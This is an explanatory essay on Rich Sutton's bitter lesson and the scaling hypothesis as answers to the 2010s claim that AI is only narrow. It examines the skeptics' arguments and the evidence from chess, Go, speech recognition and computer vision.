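# The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis as answers to the claim that AI is only narrow

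## Narrow systems and the case against worrying

In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have ended up beating methods that rely on human expertise. He called this the bitter lesson. The scaling hypothesis, in its strong version, is the bolder claim that a simple learning system will become generally intelligent if its developers make it large enough and train it on varied enough data.

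Both claims matter to the debate about AI risk because they contradict a reason people commonly gave in the 2010s for not worrying. Every impressive AI system of the time did one thing. Nothing seemed to lead from such systems to a machine with the range of a human mind, so planning for its dangers looked like a waste of effort. Many who argued this way built AI for a living, and the systems they worked with were as limited as they said.

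### How the systems of the 2010s worked

Most of the celebrated AI systems of about 2012 to 2018 contained a neural network, a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, and adds up the results. It then alters the total slightly by a fixed rule and passes it to the next layer. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the outputs might be a score for "cat" and a score for "dog".

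A neural network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network an example whose right answer is known, measures the output's error as a single number (the loss), and works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in that direction, so that w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where w is a weight, L the loss and η the size of the step. The program repeats this over millions of examples. Discover's *Smart Robots are Still Far From Reach* describes a network that learns to recognize Seattle's Space Needle. The first layer might register the brightness of single pixels and higher layers the shape of the tower, while training strengthens the connections peculiar to the tower and weakens others.

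Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training a neural network takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A larger network needs more compute per example, and a larger data set has more examples, so training compute grows roughly with network size multiplied by data set size. Neural networks were an old idea, but researchers had lacked the data and compute to make them work well. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project whose expert panels report every five years, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in 2016. The panel credited the recent successes of neural networks to huge data sets and large-scale computing, and in image recognition also to graphics chips and refined algorithms.

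Search is a different way to use compute. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means examining about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions. Each further move multiplies that number by 35. No machine can follow all these lines to the end of the game, so a chess program stops at some depth, scores the positions it has reached, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov this way in 1997, by 3.5 to 2.5.

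The scoring rule in such a program is an example of built-in structure, meaning human knowledge or assumptions that designers fix in a system in advance. Fabius Maximus' *Machines take another big step to superintelligence* (2017) reprints an abstract from the same year in which researchers at the AI company DeepMind described the strongest chess programs as a mixture of clever search, adaptations to the game and scoring rules that experts had refined over several decades. Neural networks have less built-in structure, but still some. Those used for images, for instance, are usually laid out on the assumption that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, combined the two approaches, using trained networks to propose moves and judge positions and a search to look ahead.

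### What made them narrow

A network trained to sort photographs under a thousand labels takes a grid of pixels as input and outputs a score for each label. If someone shows it a half-finished game of tic-tac-toe and asks for the next move, it will return whichever label fits best, which might be "crossword puzzle". None of its outputs stands for a move, and nothing in its training rewarded any grasp of the game. An engineer could easily train a similar network to play tic-tac-toe, but it would be a separate network, with its own data and outputs, and it could not label photographs.

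AlphaGo was a grander system with the same limitation, since all it could do was take in a board position and produce a move. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, liked to make the point with an imaginary interview. In one lecture, he had AlphaGo answer no when asked whether it could play poker, cross the street or say anything about the game it had just won. O'Reilly likewise grouped AlphaGo with Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy*, as single-purpose machines.

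A narrow system is one trained or built for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. The term describes the finished system. The procedure that produced it could be a general method, meaning one that is useful for a much wider range of tasks, since much the same training worked for photographs, speech and Go. In 2016, the AI100 panel described deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as applicable to a wide array of pattern recognition problems. A few lines later, it stressed that each application typically took years of specialized research and its own careful construction. Skeptics of AI risk emphasize the second observation.

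### The argument and its weak point

Few of them set the reasoning out step by step. Put in order, the narrowness argument runs as follows.

1. Every AI system that outperforms people does so at one task or a small family of tasks.
2. General ability needs further ingredients, such as common sense, real understanding of language and learning from a handful of examples, and nobody knows how to build them.
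3. More of the present methods, with more data and faster computers, will not supply those ingredients.
4. So danger from general AI is too remote to plan for.

Premise 1 was true, but all systems are narrow until the first general one exists, so it is little help in judging whether general AI is five years away or five hundred. Premise 2 was also hard to deny in 2016, when no one could have written down a design for common sense. But people can sometimes produce things they don't know how to design. A breeder can get a faster horse without knowing how to construct a muscle, and the engineers who trained image classifiers could not have written by hand the rules those classifiers ended up using. If enough training on enough data would produce the missing abilities, not knowing how to build them would be no great obstacle. Only premise 3, the claim that more of the same will not help, rules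 this out, so the whole argument depends on it. Someone who rejects premise 3 can accept everything said about the limits of AlphaGo and still think general AI might be close.

The argument has a second gap, between premise 3 and the conclusion. Even if a goal needs a new idea, we can't infer when that idea will come, and a distant danger can still be worth preparing for.

### What the skeptics said

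Etzioni made the most direct argument from narrowness. In the October 2016 Scientific American interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that the mark of human intelligence is its variety, since a person can play Go, cross the street and make a decent omelet. He said researchers had so far produced only "narrow savants that can do one little thing super well", and he put the existential risks decades if not centuries away. According to GeekWire, he called AlphaGo a "fancy calculator", like every other AI system in existence.

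He also had evidence for premise 2. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could pass a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for months, and none scored above 60 percent even on the multiple-choice questions. The best entries looked up which words tend to occur together. Such a program could pick an iron bat over a plastic spoon or a wooden fork as the best conductor of electricity because "iron" and "electricity" appear together in so many documents.

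To support premise 3, Etzioni pointed to how much data AI systems needed. AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, whereas no student prepares for an exam by looking through 30 million old papers marked "successful" or "not successful". *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress* (Vanian, 2016) reports that five months earlier he had called machine learning "still 99% human work", because people built the networks and chose what to feed them. If that was right, faster computers alone would not bring much progress. But he was describing how people worked at the time, which did not establish how much of that human work larger systems would still need.

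In November 2014, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued against relying on computing power for progress in AI. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub, he granted that deep learning was a real advance but denied that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would turn it into human-level intelligence. A network might find a category in videos that matches cats, he wrote, without any sense of what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. His best argument was an analogy with flight. People had flown winged machines for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and they succeeded by working out the mathematics of stalling. Faster computers helped with the calculations but were not enough by themselves. He thought a malevolent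 AI was most likely centuries away.

The analogy shows that extra computation sometimes fails to replace understanding. The question is whether intelligence resembles landing on a branch in this respect, and Brooks offered little evidence for this beyond the slow progress of earlier projects to give machines common sense.

The most famous line against worrying came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The remark comes from an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Robohub's entry for it, *The case against killer robots* (2015), is dated 27 February. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) records that he repeated the comparison in March 2016, the week of AlphaGo's match.

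Ng made a better argument than the Mars line in the 2015 interview. When the journalist asked him to project faster computers forty years ahead, he answered that human-level AI needs "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". His evidence was machine translation. Programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. This bears directly on premise 3, because engineers had already supplied more of the same and the result disappointed. The comparison shows that people learn more from each sentence, but not that the machine's way of learning has a ceiling below human level. These systems had also trained only on translations.

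In the written answer *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng attributed AI's limits at the time to the supply of labeled examples. He named learning from unlabeled data, which is much more plentiful, as one of the exciting alternatives. He added that everyone hoped for a breakthrough but nobody could predict when one would come. That is a reason to be uncertain about dates, which fits poorly with the confidence of the Mars comparison.

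The One Hundred Year Study gave these views something like official standing. Its 2016 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and said that no general-purpose AI existed. This support was not wholly independent, since Brooks and Etzioni were two of the panel's seventeen members. The panel based its reassurance on the fact that no machine had long-term goals and intentions of its own or was likely to have them soon, rather than on the narrowness of AI. It also held that a pocket calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. On that view there is no barrier in principle between narrow and general systems, though it does not follow that more scale brings more generality.

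Two leaders of the project, Grosz and Stone, later emphasized narrowness more. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They argued that driving a car and folding laundry require very different algorithms, and that people are wrong to assume a machine that does one clever thing can do related ones. Brooks had warned of a similar error in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015). The warning was sound, but it shows only that one reason for expecting general AI soon is a bad one.

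Nearly all these statements include the claim that AI lacks intentions. Brooks wrote that deep learning gives a machine no goals or wants, Ng saw no path by which software would "turn evil", and Etzioni complained that the dystopian view equates intelligence with autonomy (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). This claim is separate from the argument that AI is narrow. General AI would disprove the narrowness argument, but the argument about intentions might still hold, because a system could be able to do almost anything and still have no aims of its own.

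### Two ways to answer

Some critics at the time disputed the conclusion but not premise 3. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research replied that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists generally did. They wanted safety work to begin anyway, because making such systems safe would probably take several decades.

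The same dispute arose over a 2016 survey in which Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of them replied, a response rate of 41 percent. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by this logic one should ignore climate change too. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Dafoe and Russell also noted that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford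 dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

This answer is good, but it concedes the skeptics' picture of the technology, which later events have put in doubt. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, summarizes the third report of the One Hundred Year Study. The study's panel credits the chief advances in generative AI over the last five years to ever more compute and data, but notes that this approach is running into constraints. It also says that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging, and that few people predicted where AI would be today. We cannot tell from this hindsight whether anyone in the 2010s had good grounds for rejecting premise 3.

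The other answer is that there were such grounds, because general methods of search and learning had repeatedly overtaken hand-built designs as compute grew. Sutton described this pattern in the essay quoted in AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021). On this view, if the pattern continued, it could be expected to eventually produce the general abilities that nobody knew how to build. The strength of this reply depends on whether the history is right, which Brooks for one disputed, on whether it led anyone to foresee general systems or only better narrow ones, and on what it implied about when general systems would arrive.

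## The bitter lesson, premise by premise

Sutton's essay, published on 13 March 2019, is a little over a thousand words long and has no data or equations. He had spent his career on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the essay describes what he had seen happen in his field.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claims that general methods that use computation "are ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". He bases this on four historical observations:

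1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it levels off and even inhibits further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The lesson is bitter because the methods that succeed keep displacing ones that people liked better. The boldest of these claims is that built-in knowledge inhibits progress. If this knowledge only stopped helping after a while, researchers would lose little by adding it.

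### Why cheaper computing should favor general methods

Sutton's explanation is the falling cost of computation. Researchers mostly work as if their compute were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve results. Over a single project, that assumption is nearly right. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 18 months, compute per dollar grows fourfold over a three-year project, and a clever idea about the problem can easily outweigh that gain. But over twenty years it grows about 10,000-fold.

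A toy model shows what Sutton's argument assumes, though he gives no formula himself. Suppose a program built on expert knowledge starts k points ahead of a general method on some test. Each doubling of compute adds a points to the expert program's score and b points to the general method's. After n doublings, the general method leads if n·b > k + n·a, or n > k/(b − a) when b is larger than a. If the head start is 20 points and the gains are 1 and 3 points per doubling, the general method catches up after 10 doublings, which takes 15 years at 18 months per doubling. The argument fails if compute stops growing before then. It also fails if b is no larger than a, because researchers should then build in expert knowledge as well as scale up.

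A lot depends on whether built-in knowledge reduces what a system gains from extra compute. Sutton concedes that building in knowledge and using more compute could coexist, but says that they usually conflict. Researchers have limited time to divide between the two, and they become psychologically committed to their approach. He also says that human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. The first two reasons are about researchers rather than the programs themselves, so a well-run team might avoid them.

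Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries. They should build in only the methods that can discover such things. Skeptics in 2016 pointed out that nobody knew how to write down common sense. If Sutton is right, nobody ever will, but nobody needs to because these methods can learn it.

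An earlier generation of researchers called the two sides weak and strong methods. Weak methods, such as search and learning, use only general principles and so apply to almost any problem. Strong methods use knowledge of the particular problem. To find a quick way across a city, a weak method would try many routes and keep the fastest, while a strong one would use a taxi driver's rule about which bridge to avoid after four o'clock. The names reflect an expectation that strong methods would work better, and early experience supported it. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began in 1957, searched for steps that would reduce the difference between a starting point and a goal. It solved small puzzles, but larger problems had far too many possibilities to search. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that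 the weak methods "have just totally won", and that the choice between weak and strong methods had been the biggest question of AI's early days.

### Chess: search with a great deal of chess in it

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. He writes that Deep Blue won through massive, deep search, and that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game. They protested that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

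Deep Blue certainly searched a lot. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine the three built at IBM. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips, and on its longer searches during the match it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could follow every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting both players' moves. With 35 legal moves per position, there are around 3 × 10¹⁸ such lines, but three minutes at that speed covers only about 2 × 10¹⁰ positions. Alpha-beta search makes up the difference. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, which in the best case reduces the number of lines to roughly its square root, about 2 × 10⁹. Alpha-beta search works for many two-player games, so it is a general method in Sutton's sense.

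The speed was also deliberate. Hsu recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of the designers' original goals was to see what would happen if they made a chess machine like Belle, a champion of the early 1980s, a thousand times faster.

But a search that stops after 12 moves has to score the positions it reaches, and Deep Blue's scoring was full of chess knowledge. Its chips recognized about 8,000 patterns, most of which the team had devised and weighted by hand. One rule concerned a rook behind a pawn of its own that might capture an enemy pawn. Since the capture would clear the rook's path, the rook got about half the credit it would get for an open column. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game of the match. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen cites it in his notes on Sutton's essay and concludes that Deep Blue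 was a hybrid that owed its success as much to expert knowledge as to search.

The history of the project supports him. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in February 1996. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the scoring function. They also had a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, prepare openings with help from three others, and used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to nudge the program toward accepted moves. Since speed and knowledge both increased between the matches, we can't tell from the results which mattered more, and a one-point margin over six games would be weak evidence in any case.

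Campbell and colleagues also describe the conflict Sutton sees between knowledge and compute. In an ordinary chess program, every new scoring rule takes time to calculate, so even a better rule can slow the search enough to make the program play worse. Deep Blue avoided this because its chips calculated the score in a fixed time, however many of the available patterns the team used. In terms of the toy model, the team got the head start without giving up the gains from speed.

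The Deep Blue case supports Sutton's claim that large-scale search beat attempts to play chess as people do, but it doesn't show that built-in knowledge held anyone back in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human scoring rules, came two decades later, and Nielsen guesses that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

### Go: taking the human games away

Go was much harder to search than chess. A player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 3.9 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Nobody had a reliable rule for scoring an unfinished game, either. Sutton writes that the long effort to use human knowledge to avoid search proved irrelevant, or worse, "once search was applied effectively at scale". Applying search effectively to Go took a good deal of invention, because the kind of search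 that won at chess did not work.

Monte Carlo tree search worked. A program using it runs many simulated continuations, returns more often to the moves that have turned out well, and averages the results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that such programs had reached strong amateur level before AlphaGo, but only with substantial help from handcrafted rules about Go. Programs that learned by playing against themselves had reached weak amateur level.

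AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks. Its designers trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves and then improved it through self-play. They trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position. The human games gave the search a short list of sensible moves to consider, which matters a great deal when there are 250 possible moves.

AlphaGo Zero, the later version that the same paper introduces, used no human games. It had a single network, which started with random weights. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. A tree search of 1,600 simulations then used these outputs to arrive at better move probabilities, π. The program chose its moves from π, finished the game against itself, and recorded the result, z, as +1 or −1. Training adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the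 loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search found, and the last discourages very large weights. Because the network learned to reproduce the search's results, the next search started from a better guess and improved on it. Search therefore produced training data as well as moves, and with more computation the program could generate more of that data.

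After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days. They compared the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

| Program | Learned from human games | Handcrafted Go features | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
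|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 48 Google AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, at the start | Yes | 4 Google AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | 4 Google AI chips | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | No | Not given | 3,055 |

A less famous experiment by Silver and colleagues is the most useful one for judging Sutton. They trained a second network, with the same design as the self-taught one, to imitate human players. It played better at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it. This matches the pattern Sutton describes, in which methods built on human knowledge lead early and are later overtaken.

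It is harder to say how much the human games hurt performance. The imitating network learned only from a fixed collection of games, while the self-play network kept producing new ones. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it started from human games and then improved through the same self-play method. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, but Master was still more than 1,100 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, so starting from human games seems to have been a moderate handicap at most. Master also used handcrafted features, and the match can't separate their effect from that of the human games.

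Better design also mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and found that a newer type of layered network added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Neither change put any knowledge of Go into the program, but people had to think of both. AlphaGo Zero also kept a little built-in structure: the rules and scoring of the game, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original.

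Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's program that had learned backgammon through self-play. He added that it was quite a bit of scaling and that the search was new. Anyone who looked at self-play in Go in the years between the two programs would have seen a general method failing.

### Speech: a disputed contest and a clearer victory

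In 1971, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding teams to build machines that could understand spoken sentences. The target for 1976 was a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, with fewer than 10 percent of sentences misunderstood. A study group under Allen Newell had advised using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from raw sound to meaning (Huang, Baker and Reddy, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, 2014). The Hearsay-II system followed this advice closely. Separate modules for syllables, words, grammar and so on posted guesses to a shared "blackboard", where other modules could extend or reject them.

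James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, took a statistical approach with their system Dragon, which used a hidden Markov model. The model treats speech as the output of a process that can't be observed directly. This process moves between hidden states, say from one part of a vowel to another, and each state produces sounds. Both the moves and the sounds have probabilities that a learning algorithm can estimate from recordings. To recognize speech, the system looks for the sequence of words most likely to have produced the sound.

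According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, Harpy, built by another Carnegie Mellon student, Bruce Lowerre, won this competition. Sutton writes that the statistical methods won, but Harpy's grammar and pronunciation rules came from people. A program combined these rules in advance into one network of 15,000 nodes, which contained every sentence the system could accept. Harpy then compared the incoming sound with this network from left to right, keeping every path that scored close to the best one and dropping the rest. It misunderstood 5 percent of the test sentences, and Hearsay-II misunderstood at least 9 percent. Harpy could keep more possibilities open, so it discarded the right answer less often.

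Speech researchers disagree about what this proved. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group and did not compete, thought Dragon was clearly the best system. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, groups Harpy with the systems that relied on templates and hand-written rules, and calls it the best of them. Huang and colleagues group Harpy with Dragon, because both searched a single model instead of coordinating many modules. None of these judges is neutral. Jelinek's group also used hidden Markov models, and among Huang's colleagues, Baker was one of Dragon's creators and Reddy led the laboratory that produced Dragon, Harpy and Hearsay. Harpy was a hybrid, like Deep Blue, and its result is better evidence for broad search than for learning.

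The clearer victory came at IBM over the next decade. Jelinek's group looked for the word sequence W that maximizes P(A|W)·P(W), where A is the recorded sound. The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all, which lets a machine choose "too many" over "two many" even though they sound identical. The group expected to need English grammar to estimate the second factor, and a linguist on the team promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. They instead used trigrams, estimating the probability of each word from the two before it by counting how often the three occur together in a large body of text. Many acceptable triples never occur in the text, so they blended these counts with counts for pairs and single words.

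This model is absurd as a theory of English, and linguists knew it, but it was hard to beat. Jelinek reports that adding parts of speech did not help, although his group remained "sure" that a proper grammatical model would do better. The group did gain from one piece of phonetic knowledge, that neighboring sounds affect how people pronounce a sound. They built this into the form of a model and estimated its parameters from recordings.

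Of the four fields, speech recognition has the best example of knowledge that first helped and later hindered, and it comes from the later move to deep learning. For about 30 years, engineers converted recorded sound into hand-designed features before giving it to a recognizer. Huang and colleagues say this significantly improved the statistical systems of the time, even though it discarded some of the information in the sound. Deep neural networks could use that information, so researchers went back to less processed recordings and let the networks learn their own features.

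Data was at least as important here as cheap computing. Huang and colleagues call the statistical framework, together with computing infrastructure and massive training data, the most significant driving force in the field. Sutton mentions huge training sets but treats the falling cost of computation as the ultimate cause. Researchers who anticipated his essay had stressed either computing or data. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that the performance of AI programs had depended on the power of the computers available. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill found that simple learning programs kept getting better at choosing between easily confused words as the training text grew to a billion words. Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued in 2009 that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

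### Vision: from designed features to learned ones

Sutton gives computer vision only four sentences. He writes that early researchers thought of seeing as a search for edges, generalized cylinders or SIFT features, and that the field has since discarded all of this. Generalized cylinders are tube-like shapes that a designer can combine into a model of an object, such as a body with four legs. SIFT, a technique from 1999, describes small patches of a picture by the directions in which brightness changes, so that a program can recognize the same corner of a building in two photographs taken from different distances. In such systems, people decided which features mattered, and any learning came afterwards.

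A deep network learns the features too. The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with five guesses per picture. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right answer about 15 percent of the time, while the best entry built on hand-designed features missed it about 26 percent.

Sutton says that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position. For a grayscale image, a unit with a 3 by 3 pixel patch needs nine weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 image would need 50,176, and it would have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Convolution saves a lot of learning because designers used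 something they know about images.

Nielsen makes this objection, writing that the best image networks used quite a few image-specific ideas and that attempts to do without them were interesting but seemed like stunts. Sutton's essay also has some internal tension, since it lists symmetries among the things not to build in, and convolution builds in a symmetry by treating an object the same way wherever it appears. A weaker claim still holds, which is that systems got much better as designers moved from specifying what objects look like to specifying a few general facts about pictures.

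### What would refute the lesson

Nielsen mainly objects to the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. If a hand-built system is still ahead today, a defender of the lesson can always answer that the general method needs more time, so no finite stretch of history can refute the claim.

A testable version of Sutton's claim would include a task and an amount of compute, for example that a general method will overtake the best hand-built system at that task before compute has grown 10,000-fold. Researchers could also test the trend before that happens by training systems with and without some piece of human knowledge at several levels of compute, and seeing whether the advantage from that knowledge shrinks. If the advantage stayed constant or grew, that would count against Sutton. The AlphaGo Zero team made a similar comparison with human games, though over training time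 rather than across levels of compute.

Lattice field theory, in which physicists simulate subatomic forces on a grid of points, may be an exception to the bitter lesson. Nielsen quotes Kyle Cranmer, a physicist who uses machine learning, as saying that standard deep learning is nearly hopeless there unless someone builds in the theory's symmetries. Cranmer says that learning without them seems to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. If it is exponential, each doubling of compute lets the general method handle only a slightly bigger problem, and it might never catch up. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

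That seems a sensible limit. We should expect knowledge to hold a system back when the knowledge is approximate and the system can't unlearn it. A chess player's rule about rooks is right most of the time, so a program that relies on it will eventually lose some games because of it. More compute won't find an exception to a symmetry of a physical theory, because the symmetry holds exactly.

Nielsen also cites integer factorization, splitting a number into its prime factors, where better algorithms based on human understanding had brought far more progress than Moore's law. He adds that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He answers the objection that these aren't AI problems by saying that it defines AI as whatever hand-built methods are bad at. The operating-system example has weakened since he wrote, because language models now write a lot of software.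 But the calculator example still holds, since even a very capable model does better to use a conventional program for long multiplication.

Sutton also draws his cases from what he describes as some of the most prominent examples, and examples become prominent because somebody succeeded. A fair test would include the general methods that researchers scaled up without result, several of which appear in the histories above. The General Problem Solver failed on large problems, chess-style search failed at Go, and self-play did poorly at Go for years. Machine translation, Ng's disappointing example from 2015, belongs on the list too.

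In most of these cases a general method eventually won, as Sutton would predict, but it was usually a different one from the method tried earlier. Chess-style search never mastered Go, and translation improved when researchers replaced the older statistical systems with neural networks. Sutton allows for this when he says the breakthroughs in games and speech came once computing power was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding the means could take a year or thirty, and we can't predict which from the falling price of chips. The argument also runs some risk of being circular, because it is easy to recognize a method that scales after it has won, but a supporter of weak methods in 1990 would have had a dozen to choose from.

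### A pattern, a piece of advice or a law

People use the essay in at least three ways, and the evidence does not support them equally. As a description of the past, it holds up fairly well. In chess, Go, speech and vision, approaches that relied more on computation eventually beat those that relied most on human expertise. But the first systems to break through, such as Deep Blue, Harpy and AlphaGo, combined the two, and versions that relied less on human expertise came later. The third premise of the narrowness argument is that more data and faster computers will not supply the missing abilities. This history alone casts doubt on that premise, because experts had been confident about similar limits in fields they knew well, and had been wrong.

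How useful the lesson is as advice to researchers depends on how long they can wait. Nielsen points out that even if Sutton is right, researchers still don't know whether to bet on knowledge, computation or a mixture over the next five to ten years. The Deep Blue team had 15 months between matches and was probably right to spend them on chess. Patel asked Sutton why one couldn't start with human knowledge and add the scalable methods afterwards. Sutton answered that this need not be bad but in practice always has been, and speculated that the reason is that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. The speech company Dragon, led by James Baker, is a better model for people with customers to serve. Huang and colleagues describe its policy as making the best recognizer that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Dragon took 15 years to reach its goal of continuous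 dictation, and its advantage came from simplified algorithms that gave more accuracy for the computation they used, rather than from radically new ones.

The third use, as a law about the future, has the weakest support. The economist Joy Buchanan, in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026), counts AlphaZero among the evidence that Sutton was right about scaling, but notes that no known law of nature requires AI to keep improving. The cost of computation might also stop falling. Nielsen expected Moore's law to slow gradually and the lesson to weaken with it, though he guessed that computing power per dollar might still grow by another factor of a million over the next few decades.

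Sutton does not defend the law either. On his account, the lesson works because compute grows exponentially while the supply of human expertise hardly grows at all. Patel asked whether it would still apply if AI systems could do research themselves, since the number of researchers would then grow as fast as compute and careful hand-crafting might become worthwhile again. Sutton replied that the lesson was an empirical observation about one 70-year period, and that it "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

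## What counts as built-in human knowledge

Sutton advises researchers to build in general methods and leave out what they know about the problem. To follow that advice, they have to tell the two apart, which is easy with a chess rule about rooks but hard with a modern neural network, because people chose its layout, collected its data, wrote its labels and decided what counts as an error.

Brooks replied to Sutton's essay six days after it appeared, arguing in *A Better Lesson* (19 March 2019) that Sutton had counted only some of this work. Two of his six objections concern slowing chips and energy use, and the other four concern human design and human data.

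### The ingenuity that moved elsewhere

Brooks's first example is convolution, which builds in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks's second example is a stop sign with tape on it, which one network mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red, and they can recognize red in very different light. Tens of millions of training images had not taught the network to do that. Engineers could collect and label far more images, but Brooks thought this would build in human knowledge just as much as programming a color-correction stage would. His third objection is that people also design a particular network and training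 procedure for most problems. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without human help when people have only changed how they help.

The stop sign is a weaker example than it looks, because researchers had calculated where to put the tape to fool that specific network. But Brooks is right to count human work done outside the program. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest depended on people who had labeled over a million photographs, though none of their work appears as a rule in its program.

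How often people have to repeat such work matters for the narrowness argument. Researchers invented convolution once, and engineers have since used it to recognize cats, detect tumors and play Go. Labels for a million animal photographs don't help with transcribing speech, so someone has to pay for new ones. Etzioni's remark that machine learning was still 99 percent human work counts against general AI only if people must repeat most of that work for every task.

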